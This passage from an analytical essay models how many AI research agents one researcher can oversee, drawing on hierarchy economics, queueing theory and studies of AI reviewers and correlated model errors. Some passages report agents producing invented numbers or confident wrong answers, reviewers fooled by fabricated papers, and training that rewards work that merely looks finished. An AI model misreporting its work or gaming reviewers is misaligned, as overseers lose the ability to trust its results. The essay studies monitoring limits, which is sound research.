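She may have to move to harder work anyway, because a project needs only so many ablation studies. The model assumes an unlimited supply of worthwhile projects, and Ide and Talamàs note that it does not explain where projects come from. Garicano considers what happens if there is more computing power than opportunities to use it. Agents then cost nothing to rent, and if they are autonomous, people who know less than the agents have no work. In research, finding more projects is part of an expert's job, and the formula leaves out the time this takes.

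The number of agents per researcher could therefore stay flat for years while the agents improve a lot. Anyone using that number to track progress would need to know whether the agents' assignments had changed.

It also matters which exceptions a better agent stops passing up. *The Turing Valley*, another paper by Ide and Talamàs, drops the assumption that people and AI can be ranked on a single scale. Suppose the agents in the running case pass up 40 tasks in every 100 and the researcher can solve 20 of them. She answers two exceptions an hour, so she adds one result an hour. Now suppose an upgrade lets the agents solve ten more tasks:

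- If these are ten that she could not solve, she can solve 20 of the 30 that still reach her, and she adds 1.33 results an hour.
- If these are ten that she could solve, only 10 of the remaining 30 are within her ability, and she adds 0.67.

In both cases the exception share falls to 30% and her span rises to 13, but her time becomes more valuable in one and less valuable in the other. The paper finds that an improvement in what AI is already good at always raises the value of human time. An improvement where people have the advantage can raise or lower that value, because the improvement removes problems of both kinds.

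The effect also depends on whether people and AI can combine what they know. Suppose an agent understands the code and the researcher understands the statistics, and a problem needs both. If she can build on the agent's partial work, she may solve a problem that neither could solve alone. This increases the team's output without changing her span, because the agent still passes up the same number of problems.

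### An AI solver above AI workers

In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm uses AI in both layers. If one agent cannot solve a problem, another cannot either, so asking it would waste computing power. This follows from the assumptions that all agents have the same knowledge and that knowledge alone determines whether an attempt succeeds.

Agents can differ in knowledge if the solver is a stronger model. Ide and Talamàs show that when several models need similar amounts of computing power, firms use only the best one, but they may also use a weaker model if it is much cheaper to run. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per task and solves 60% of tasks, while a stronger one costs 10 units per task and solves those and another 20%. Giving every task to the stronger model costs 10 units per task. If the cheap model tries every task first and passes on those it cannot solve, the average cost is 1 +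 0.4 × 10 = 5 units per task.

Either way, 20% of tasks reach the researcher, and if each takes her half an hour, she can direct 20 agents. The stronger model therefore saves her time, and the weaker one only saves computing power. The number of agents she can direct depends on the share of tasks that the last AI system in the chain cannot solve, not on how many systems tried before it.

The AI solvers also add to the number of agents running at once. Twenty cheap agents together pass on four tasks an hour, and if the stronger model takes two hours on each, eight copies of it are running at any time. The researcher then has 28 agents running but hears only from the eight solvers.

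More computing power could help even without a stronger model, because a model that fails at a task may succeed on a second attempt. If each attempt had a 60% chance of success regardless of the task, a second attempt would solve 24 of the 40 exceptions, whereas it would solve none if success depended only on the task's difficulty. The actual number is presumably in between. If half of the exceptions were due to bad luck and a second attempt solved 60% of those, 28 would remain, and the researcher's span would rise from 10 to 14.

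A fresh context might help for another reason. An agent's context is the text it is working from, which after several hours includes its own mistaken assumptions. If an agent wrongly decided that the learning rate made a training run collapse, it may keep adjusting the learning rate. A new copy that sees only the code and the log might look for other causes. The theory can't predict how often this would work, because it doesn't account for a worker's earlier attempts at a problem.

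Two models of similar overall ability could also help each other if they were good at different things. *The Turing Valley* notes that its results would hold for two AI models as well as for a person and an AI, although AI models probably differ less from one another. Suppose each model solves 60 tasks in 100. If both solve 50 of the same tasks, the second solves 10 of the 40 that the first passes on, and 30 reach the researcher. If both solve only 30 of the same tasks, the second solves 30 of the 40, and 10 reach her. If each exception takes her half an hour, her span would be 13 with the similar pair and 40 with the dissimilar one.

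All of these arrangements need AI solvers that can detect their own failures. When a solver gives a confident wrong answer instead of reporting an exception, the error goes unnoticed, and the researcher's span rises because fewer of the problems that need attention reach the researcher.

### Organizations with several layers

A large laboratory has more than two layers, with team leaders and managers between the people who run experiments and those who set the direction. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model a hierarchy in which each task goes to a person or an AI agent, whichever costs less after allowing for risks such as unreliable work or damage to the organization's reputation. They assume that the cost of AI rises with its capability no faster than the cost of a person rises with skill.

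Under this assumption, AI leads to fewer layers of management and wider spans of control, and middle managers are particularly exposed under some conditions. The change can also be abrupt. Developers pay to train an AI system once, so the cost per task falls as more organizations use it, and AI can become cheaper than people without improving. Some organizations still use both people and AI, because the risks of using AI vary by role.

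Middle managers may be at risk of replacement because AI can take over their job of keeping easy questions from reaching the top. In the example above, eight copies of a stronger model do this for one researcher. If these copies replace a layer of junior researchers, the organization has fewer layers of people but the same number of layers in total. Studies that count only human managers would show a flatter organization in which the researcher at the top had lost most of her staff.

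Banerjee and Singh present their results as conditional on their assumptions, not as a forecast. The results depend heavily on the assumption about cost. They also describe a model by Xu and colleagues in which the span of control can rise and then fall as AI improves, or fall and then rise, depending on whether firms use AI to replace people or assist them, and in which layer. In discussing risk, they note that AI may handle large volumes of routine information well and still fail on new kinds of exceptions. This is another reason for caution, because many of the problems that reach the upper layers in research are new.

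### Answers that every agent can reuse

The theory treats an expert's knowledge as tacit, meaning that she cannot write it all down in advance and workers can learn it only by asking her. Ide and Talamàs point out that AI makes the distinction between tacit and written knowledge less clear. An AI model can learn from examples that nobody could turn into rules, and every copy can then use what it learned. Their economic model, however, keeps the AI's knowledge fixed, so the AI doesn't learn from the answers it gets.

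Recording the answers could save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose a line of work involves 50 recurring problems that each take half an hour to explain. Teaching them separately to ten human workers would take 250 hours, and teaching forty would take 1,000. If agents share a record, she explains each problem once, which takes 25 hours however many agents she has.

Reusing answers could double the researcher's span to 20 agents if half of her exceptions are recurring problems, but the span grows only as the record fills up. Suppose that half consists of these 50 problems, all equally common. By the time recurring problems have come up 50 times in all, the researcher will have answered about 32 different ones. The exception share will have fallen from 40% to about 27%, so she can direct nearly 15 agents. Gains beyond 20 agents have to come from better agents or faster answers, because the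 record doesn't help with new problems.

Writing an answer so that other agents can use it takes longer than just giving it. If the extra work takes a researcher six minutes, it saves her time on average when the recorded answer has more than a one in five chance of preventing another question that would take her half an hour. Most answers about shared tools and data would probably meet that threshold, but many about a one-off experiment would not.

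The written answer may also omit the conditions that made it right. "Lower the learning rate" could rescue one collapsed run but might only hide the fault in a run with corrupted data. An agent that finds this answer in the record may apply it without asking, so nobody hears about the exception and the error goes unnoticed. The record also becomes less useful when the group changes its architecture or takes on harder assignments, because more of the exceptions will be new.

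A good record also reduces how much the researcher adds per hour. If it raises the share of tasks that agents can solve from 60% to 80%, a researcher who can solve 90% adds one result an hour instead of one and a half. Writing down what she knows benefits the laboratory but may not benefit her.

### Where future experts come from

Garicano's result that the layers' knowledge shouldn't overlap assumes that an expert can learn to solve the rare problems without first learning to solve the common ones. He also considers the case in which the expert has to learn both. Research looks more like this second case, since someone who has never run an ablation study will find it hard to judge why one has failed. Junior researchers usually learn to solve the common problems by working on them, so if agents do all the routine work, a laboratory needs another way to train the people who direct the agents.

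The results for basic agents make this more pressing, because in the worked example the share of people who work as solvers roughly doubles while agents take over much of the work in which the new solvers would have learned the job. Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed, so in their model people become solvers without having to learn more.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study how people acquire knowledge. An apprentice does menial work for an expert in exchange for training, and the expert has a reason to prolong the training. AI affects this exchange in two ways (Kellogg Insight, 2026). It can do the menial work almost for free, so a beginner has less to offer, but it can also make a fully trained person more valuable.

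Which effect is stronger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, the value of a trained person working with AI divided by what the AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse. Another version of *Training in the Age of AI* uses the same threshold, but its ratio compares a fully trained person with a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI.

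The running case gives a rough idea of how the ratio might change, although it combines two models that measure output differently. A researcher who can solve 90% of problems adds 1.5 results an hour with agents that solve 60%. One such agent produces 0.3 results an hour alone, so the ratio is 5. With agents that solve 80%, her span doubles from 10 to 20, but she adds only one result an hour and an agent produces 0.4 alone, so the ratio falls to 2.5, just below the threshold. With these same agents, the ratio would still be 5 for a researcher who can solve everything. Training a new researcher could therefore be least worthwhile when researchers direct the most agents.

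Entry-level jobs may already be shrinking. The studies that Garicano lists find that entry-level roles in occupations exposed to AI have declined sharply since 2022, while older workers gained. Junior employment fell in firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed, and these firms promoted more of their existing staff. None of these studies looks specifically at AI researchers. In a 2022 survey of more than 200 lawyers that Ide and Talamàs cite, many worried that AI would take away the routine work that juniors learn from, but most also agreed that it let juniors take on more complex work. Junior researchers might similarly learn by answering the easier exceptions under supervision, though they would still need enough background to understand them.

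A laboratory could also keep some ablation studies for junior staff, even though agents would do them more cheaply, and count the extra cost as a training expense. But Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that a competitor can hire junior staff once they are trained. Firms used to accept this risk because juniors did useful work while they learned. If agents do that work, each laboratory has a reason to leave the training to others.

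## Models in which people must check the agents' work

The formulas so far count a task as solved whenever an agent doesn't pass it up the hierarchy, which is safe only if agents detect their own failures. Research agents don't always do so. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of automated research by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to execute and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. A researcher who looked only at the tasks agents passed up would have missed those errors.

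### How checking limits the span

The earlier formula, N = 1/(k·a·h), counts only the time that exceptions take. If the researcher also spends v hours checking each task that an agent reports as done, the average task takes a·h + (1 − a)v hours of her time. The number of agents that fills her time is then

N = 1/(k[a·h + (1 − a)v])

Suppose a check takes six minutes, so that v is 0.1 hours, and everything else is as in the running case.

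| Exception share | Agents, no checking | Agents, everything checked | Tasks per hour, everything checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 11 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 40 | 14 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 400 | 19 | 9.6 |
| 0% | No limit | 20 | 10 |

Cutting exceptions from 40% to 10% quadruples the researcher's span if she checks nothing, but slightly less than doubles it if she checks everything. If she checks everything, she can direct at most 1/(k·v), or 20, agents, however rare exceptions become, because even an agent that never asks for help gives her a report to check every two hours. If agents worked twice as fast, this limit would fall to ten agents, but she would still get through ten tasks an hour.

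Checking also changes which tools help her most. As agents improve, making their results easy to check becomes more useful than making their failures easy to diagnose. With exceptions at 40%, halving the helping time raises the span from 7.7 to 12.5, while halving the checking time raises it only to 8.7. With exceptions at 10%, halving the helping time gives a span of 17, and halving the checking time gives 21.

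All this assumes that checking an agent's work takes less time than answering its question. That may not be true in open-ended research, because an agent that says it is stuck has at least told the researcher where to look. If a check took 45 minutes, reducing exceptions from 40% to 10% would slightly lower her span, from 3.1 agents to 2.8.

### Checking only a sample

The researcher can direct more agents by checking less of their work. If she checks a quarter of the tasks they report as done, the maximum rises from 20 agents to 80, but she misses the errors in the other three quarters. The next table assumes that agents pass 10% of their tasks up to her and that 5% of what they report as done is wrong. It also assumes that a check always finds the error and that she discards the wrong result without repairing it.

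| Share checked | Agents | Results accepted per hour | Wrong results accepted per hour | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 6.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 21 | 10.3 | 0.24 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 28 | 13.6 | 0.47 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 34 | 16.9 | 0.69 | 4.1% |
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 0.90 | 4.5% |

With these numbers, checking everything is better than checking nothing if one wrong result does more harm than about 14 correct results do good. That could easily be true of an ablation study that decides the design of a large training run, but it is probably false of one of fifty exploratory runs.

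If all the reports look alike to the researcher, she can do no better than to check all of them or none. Every check takes the same time and has the same chance of finding an error, so if one is worth making, they all are. Checking only some makes sense when she can tell which reports are risky, or when she wants to know how often the agents are wrong. But if she checked a quarter of the reports, she would make about three checks an hour and find one error every six or seven hours, so she could need several working days to notice that the error rate had doubled.

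The assumption that a check always finds the error is too optimistic. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also reports a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in automated research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would score about 50%. With the records of the work itself, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A six-minute look at the conclusion would not reveal the error in the ablation study whose settings file never switched the module off. The researcher would have to compare the logs of the two runs or trace the setting through the code. If that takes 15 minutes, she can direct at most eight agents.

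Her checks may also get worse as she makes more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, accept wrong suggestions, and lose the skills they would need to step in. Even experienced developers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. This position paper doesn't estimate how quickly attention fades, but the decline matters for the formula, which treats the tenth check in an hour as equal in quality to the first.

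### When only an expert can check

The formula also leaves out what the checker knows, which Xu, Hou, Chen and Xie model in the March 2026 version of *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, the AI makes errors that look like correct answers, so the firm has a person check everything it produces. People can check answers only to problems they could have solved themselves. The senior experts know everything, and the firm decides how much the junior workers should know.

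In this model, span of control is the number of junior workers per senior expert, so it can't be compared with the number of agents in the running case. As the AI improves, the span narrows and then widens in all four ways the firm can use AI, though for different reasons.

**AI does junior tasks.** Junior workers check its output, redo what is wrong and do the remaining tasks themselves. The firm needs fewer juniors, but they still take their hardest problems to the experts, so at first there are fewer juniors per expert. With fewer juniors to pay, the firm can afford to hire more knowledgeable ones, and it has to once the AI attempts problems that its current juniors can't check. As the juniors become more knowledgeable, they ask the experts for less help, so each expert can support more of them. If the AI is very capable and very reliable, every junior knows everything and the firm needs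 no experts.

AI helps juniors with problems beyond their own knowledge, but they can't check its answers, so the experts must. The firm also responds by hiring juniors who know less, which sends more work to the experts and narrows the span. Later, the span widens again because checking an AI-assisted answer takes an expert much less time than solving the problem from scratch. This arrangement saves expert time only if checking answers and correcting the wrong ones is quicker than answering the questions directly. If a check takes six minutes and an answer takes half an hour, it would save time at any error rate below 80%.

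**AI answers the juniors' questions in place of the experts.** An expert still checks each piece of work done with the AI's guidance. The span falls abruptly when the firm adopts the AI, because the firm immediately switches to less knowledgeable juniors who ask far more questions. The span then rises as the AI becomes more capable, because the AI takes over questions from the experts while the amount juniors should know stays the same.

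AI speeds up the experts' own answers, which is like the fall in helping time in Garicano's model. Because each answer takes less time, the firm hires juniors who ask more questions, and for a while the extra questions take up more time than the faster answers save.

The next table shows the size of these movements, calculated with an error rate of 20% and values that Xu and colleagues use in their illustrations. "Capability" runs from 0 to 1 and means the share the AI takes over, whether of tasks, of the junior's knowledge gap, of the range of questions or of the expert's answering time.

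| Use of AI | Span before AI | Lowest span | Span at capability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does junior tasks | 3.4 | 3.25 | 12 |
| Helps juniors | 3.6 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
| Answers juniors' questions | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Speeds up experts | 3.6 | 3.25 | 5.2 |

In three of the four cases, the span narrows by at most about a tenth, which would be hard to detect in data on real firms. In two cases, the span is still narrower than at the start when the AI is nearly as capable as it can be. So "narrows, then widens" is a fair description of how the span changes, but the organization won't necessarily end up flatter.

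The values are illustrative, and the model assumes that a competent checker never misses an error. The paper does mention work by Bastani and Cachon suggesting that keeping people vigilant can cost more as errors become rarer.

The case in which AI does junior tasks most closely matches a research group. It mainly shows that checkers need to know more as agents become more capable. If a researcher wants an assistant to check ablation studies for her, the assistant must be able to run such studies, and if agents start testing new architectures, the assistant must be able to do that too. As agents improve, there is more work to check and fewer people who can check it for her.

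### A minimum amount of attention per subordinate

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, reaches a ceiling by a more direct route. Each subordinate takes up some share of a manager's time. Part of this is routine coordination, which AI can reduce almost to nothing. The rest, f, goes on consequential decisions at points where the work could go in materially different directions and nobody can cheaply try the alternatives first. If c₀ is the share of time that a subordinate takes before AI and K is the amount of AI capital, the share afterwards is

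f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

where γ measures how effectively AI reduces the routine part. The manager's span is 1 divided by this share. As K grows, the second term disappears and the span approaches 1/f.

In one of Farach's examples, each subordinate initially takes 30% of a manager's time, and AI can never reduce that share below 6%. With γ at 1, a manager's span is 3.3 subordinates with no AI capital, 5.6 with one unit and 12 with ten units. The 6% floor limits the span to 16.7 however much AI capital is added. Without the floor, the span would be 37 at ten units.

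The ceiling of 20 agents in the checking formula has the same form. An agent that finishes a task every two hours and needs six minutes of checking for each takes three minutes of the researcher's time every hour, so f is k·v, or 0.05. Farach's floor is a fixed share of time per subordinate, so a faster subordinate does more work for the same attention, but in the checking formula a faster agent produces more to check, so the floor rises. The checking formula is closer to the truth if the researcher must make decisions about each result, and Farach's is closer if the researcher decides only the direction of an agent's work.

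A researcher's span has a ceiling only if each additional agent requires some minimum amount of her time. If she spends a quarter of her day setting priorities, however many agents she has, her span falls by a quarter but can still grow without limit as each agent needs less of her time.

Farach warns that the floors are assumed rather than measured, and that the numerical examples aren't evidence about firms. The model concerns human managers and workers, so extending it to someone who supervises AI agents would need a separate test of whether each extra agent takes a fixed minimum of attention. Farach suggests testing for such a minimum by checking whether the time spent reviewing each subordinate's decisions persists as routine work is automated.

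The nearest evidence measures AI judgment and doesn't directly measure managers' time. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues built from decision points in software and research projects. Models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. The second kind looks like a decision a person might have to make. But training raised one model's accuracy on unseen engineering decisions by 17.9 percentage points, and advice from earlier runs raised an agent's success on 41 tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. With gains this large, any minimum these decisions set on managers' time may not last long. The benchmark also includes no results for people choosing before the outcome is known.

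### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues more broadly that human effort will stay proportional to the size of the job however good agents become. The paper treats a job as a long series of small decisions. An agent can infer what the person wants for routine decisions, but she must specify what she wants for novel ones. She must also check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces. If each of these four tasks takes a constant amount of time per decision, a job with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human time. Better agents reduce the time per decision, but the total stays proportional to the size of the job unless the time for all four tasks falls to zero.

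Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is largely built into the premises, so the argument is only as good as they are. There are five.

- **Decisions are roughly independent.** In practice one answer can settle many. If the researcher rules that every ablation in a project must retune the learning rate, she has answered a question that might otherwise come up in fifty runs. Liang grants that this reduces her effort, possibly by a lot, but expects it to stay close to proportional "in practice", which is an assertion and not a result.
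- **Each decision is either novel or routine.** Allowing for degrees of novelty doesn't alter the conclusion, as long as every decision keeps some minimum chance of needing a person.
- **Checking means inspecting the output.** Tests and formal proofs can do much of this automatically. They can't supply the specification, since being able to recognize a right answer doesn't tell an agent what the researcher wanted.
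- **The person knows what she wants at the outset.** In research she often finds out only after seeing the first results, which keeps her more involved and strengthens the argument.
- **Agents don't learn during the job.** If they did, the novel share could shrink as the job went on, and human effort could grow much more slowly than the job. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the argument to fail.

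The last premise is weaker than it looks. Liang means an agent whose general abilities improve as it works, which current systems don't manage, but a shared record of the researcher's answers has some of the same effect without changing the model. Once her answer to a problem is on record, that problem takes no more of her time when it recurs, though the time she spends on new problems still grows with the amount of work.

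Liang's argument about accumulating errors has a different problem. Liang concludes that the need for checks falls only slowly as agents improve, but it seems to fall quickly under the formula Liang uses. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an undetected error between checks below 20%, a person would have to check its work every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the person would have to check every 223 steps, and at 99.99%, every 2,231. Each extra nine makes checks ten times rarer, and Liang assumes that each extra nine takes about the same engineering effort.

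Even if effort stays proportional, we can infer little from that about how many agents a person can direct. The formula with checking is already proportional, since each task takes an average of 0.26 hours of the researcher's time in the running case. Cutting this to 0.026 hours would raise her span from 7.7 agents to 77, and effort would still be proportional. The limit on her span depends on whether the time per task has a minimum, and how high that minimum is. Farach assumes this quantity, while Liang leaves it open.

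Liang also applies the argument to groups of people who each direct agents. Since everyone's output has to fit together, people who produce more create more integration work for their colleagues. In one example, the team that finishes a fixed project soonest has 100 people without AI, but only 18 when each person works ten times as fast. The project then takes 45% less time. The parameters are invented, but the mechanism suggests that several researchers who each direct many agents could slow each other down even if none of them is overloaded alone.

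### Replacing judgment with trials and AI reviewers

Farach partly accepts the objection that computing can replace much of this human attention. Where agents can try the alternatives in parallel using few resources, Farach argues, computation can replace judgment in making a decision. Instead of asking the researcher why a training run collapsed, an agent could repeat the run at four learning rates, with and without the module, and see which runs don't collapse.

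If such trials resolved half of the exceptions in the running case, her span with checking would rise from 7.7 agents to 11. The ceiling would stay at 20, because someone still has to check what the trials seem to show. Trials also don't help when a run is too expensive to repeat or the answer arrives too late, and someone has to choose which trials to run. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes a system called The AI Scientist, concludes from observing the system that it lacks the strategic judgment to prioritize high-impact directions.

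AI reviewers could reduce the checking that people must do, and there is evidence that they find errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, at about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as the deletion of a statement that the paper reported all its measures.

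An AI reviewer is useful even if the researcher has to confirm what it finds, because it shows her which reports to check. Take the agents that pass 10% of their tasks up to her and are wrong in 5% of their reports. Suppose a reviewer flags 71% of the wrong reports and mistakenly flags 20% of the sound ones, and she checks only the flagged reports. She can direct 28 agents, the same number as when she checked a random quarter of the reports. But about 1.5% of all reports are now wrong and get past her, compared with nearly 4% under random checking.

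The 20% is a guess, and a lot depends on it. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been valid criticisms of the original papers, but a researcher would have to read them all to find out. At a minute per comment, that would take about 51 minutes per paper.

Reviewers can also be fooled. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to deceive them. An agent whose training rewards whatever a reviewer approves can have a similar effect without intending to deceive. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, explains that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect invented citations or methods that differ from the code, so its team recruited human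 experts to review the system's papers.

Human review sets a fairly low standard for AI reviewers to beat, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that peer reviewers catch fewer errors than people tend to assume, and that large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the psychology results they tested and 61% of those in experimental economics. It also reports that automated verifiers found nearly all of the planted execution failures when given the execution logs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. An AI reviewer that reads every log in full might well catch more than a tired researcher who skims the conclusions.

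### Errors that models share

Several reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. The models tended to fail on the same items, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.39. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n judges, with average correlation r, is

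n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports about 3.5 independent votes from ten other judges.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Models also tended to overrate weaker models when grading them, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. A laboratory that uses a strong model to review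 the work of cheap agents should expect some overrating.

These results seem to conflict with Litvak's, where pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Part of the difference is in how the reviewers are combined. A panel that votes catches an error only if a majority of reviewers spot it. If any single reviewer can raise an alarm, only one has to spot the error, so even a modest difference between models helps, but false alarms also add up. Litvak's data still show shared blind spots. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping all of them would have been only about 1.5%, yet seven errors did.

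In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and technical writing that contained 150 planted errors. When the model that had written the material reviewed it in a fresh session and a different model also reviewed it, the two reviews together caught 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and Song could not verify some of the baseline records.

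None of these tests involved checking real ablation studies. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is very different from deciding whether a comparison was fair, and an execution log gives a reviewer evidence that the judges in Kohli's panel didn't have. Still, the errors that matter most here are those that both the agent and its reviewer tend to make, because these reach the researcher approved by both.

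### Control lost across layers

A laboratory could go further and put several layers of AI reviewers and AI team leaders between the agents and the researcher, so that she deals only with the top layer. Farach cites Williamson (1967) and Calvo and Wellisz (1978) among the economic works on how supervision limits the size of organizations. Williamson argued that each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended, and that these losses multiply. If each layer carries out 95% of what the layer above intended, three layers carry out about 86% of what the researcher intended.

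A loss of that size needn't stop an organization from growing when workers are cheap. With ten subordinates under each supervisor, going from one layer to three increases the number of agents from 10 to 1,000. The work that matches the researcher's intention rises from the equivalent of 9.5 agents to about 857. But the equivalent of 143 agents is doing something she didn't want, up from half of one, and she has no more time to find out which agents those are. Because later experiments in research build on earlier results, unwanted work that she can't identify can be worse than having fewer results.

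Calvo and Wellisz showed that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works, including whether workers can tell when they are being watched. Qian (1994) jointly determined the number of layers, the spans and the pay, accounting for the cost of monitoring. Both attribute the loss of control to employees who put in less effort when they can get away with it. AI agents don't shirk for the same reasons, but the result could be much the same if an instruction loses a condition each time an agent restates it, or if training rewards work for looking finished.

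Song describes a small pilot, from an earlier report that was also not peer reviewed, which suggests how this might happen. An AI worker produced something, an AI verifier checked it, and an AI director reviewed them both. When the verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions, they simply confirmed them. Hiding those conclusions seems to matter more than adding stages.

Errors that every available model misses limit what extra layers of AI review can achieve, even if every reviewer works independently. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 of every 100 silent errors, and no available model would notice 15 of the 30 it misses. A second reviewer that catches 70% of the other 15 leaves about 20 errors in total, a third leaves about 16, and further layers can't reduce the total below 15. If 5% of the agents' reports were wrong to begin with, at least 0.75% of all reports would still be wrong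 after any amount of AI review.

The researcher can learn that figure only by checking the work herself, since the remaining errors are those the AI reviewers can't detect. At six minutes a check, 400 checks would take her 40 hours and turn up about three errors. If the true rate were twice as high, she would expect six, and with numbers this small she could easily mistake one rate for the other.

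## Waiting time and experiments on supervising several machines

In the running case, the capacity formula gives ten agents, but this assumes that each question arrives just as the researcher finishes answering the previous one. In practice, questions arrive irregularly, so fewer than ten agents are at work.

### A queue of agents with one researcher

In the machine-repair model, a fixed number of machines share one repairer. Each machine runs for a random time, breaks down and waits for repair. In the running example, an agent works for five hours on average between exceptions, and the researcher takes half an hour on average to resolve each one. In the simplest version, both times are exponentially distributed, so an agent that has worked for hours without trouble is as likely to get stuck in the next minute as one that has just started.

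When j agents are working, they raise j/5 exceptions an hour between them, and the researcher settles two an hour if anyone is waiting. Over a long period, the number of working agents must rise from j − 1 to j as often as it falls from j to j − 1. If p(j) is the share of the time that exactly j agents are working, then

p(j) × j/5 = p(j − 1) × 2, which gives p(j) = p(j − 1) × 10/j

With two agents, the states with zero, one and two agents working have relative weights of 1, 10 and 10 × 10/2 = 50. Both agents are working 50/61 of the time, or 82%, and the researcher is then free. She spends the other 18% answering questions. Each half hour of answers allows five hours of agent work, so an average of 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 agents are working. For a team of N agents, the average is 10 × (1 − p(N)).

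| Agents | Working on average | Researcher's time spent answering | Average wait before she starts on a question | Tasks settled per hour | Average time to settle a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | 52% | 19 minutes | 2.6 | 2.3 hours |
| 8 | 6.6 | 66% | 33 minutes | 3.3 | 2.4 hours |
| 10 | 7.9 | 79% | 52 minutes | 3.9 | 2.5 hours |
| 11 | 8.4 | 84% | 64 minutes | 4.2 | 2.6 hours |
| 15 | 9.6 | 96% | 2.3 hours | 4.8 | 3.1 hours |
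| 20 | 10.0 | almost 100% | 4.5 hours | 5.0 | 4.0 hours |

Ten agents therefore settle about four tasks an hour instead of five. The eleventh agent adds only half an agent's work, and the twentieth adds about 2% of an agent's work. Most of the loss comes from the irregular timing of the questions, so even if every answer took exactly half an hour, only 8.8 of 11 agents would be working on average.

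With twenty agents, half are idle at any moment. This may not matter much for fifty unrelated runs, because an idle agent uses little computing power. It matters more when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten ablation studies in sequence would take about 23 hours with six agents and 40 hours with twenty.

The researcher also can't spend every minute answering questions. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) report that in several earlier studies, people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If the same threshold applied to her, she could direct eight agents.

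Checking reduces this further, but she can check reports between questions, because an agent can start another task while its finished report waits. If she checks every report and each check takes six minutes, six agents keep her busy 67% of the time and seven keep her busy 77%. A span of six is well below the 7.7 that the formula with checking gives, and it leaves her a third of her time to decide what to study.

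### The cost of switching

Moving from one agent's problem to another's also takes time. A researcher who has been thinking about a corrupted dataset has to recall what the next agent was testing before she can judge why its run collapsed. If this adds six minutes to every exception, the maximum number of agents she can keep working falls from 10 to 8.3. The loss is greater in larger teams, with the number working falling from 5.2 to 4.9 in a team of six and from 8.4 to 7.6 in a team of 11.

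Each exception may also take longer to handle when there are more agents, because the researcher has to look over more of them before choosing which to help. If each additional agent adds one minute to every exception, the number working peaks at about seven in a team of 12 and falls to about six in a team of 20. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) used a review of earlier studies to build a similar model, in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission and eventually reduces what the team achieves.

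She could switch less often by answering questions in batches. But if she looked at them only every two hours, each question would wait an hour on average before she saw it, and an agent would spend at least 15% of its time waiting for her to look.

### Fan-out

Research on robots measures the same limit with two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. While one machine runs unattended, the operator can attend to as many others as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, therefore write

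fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

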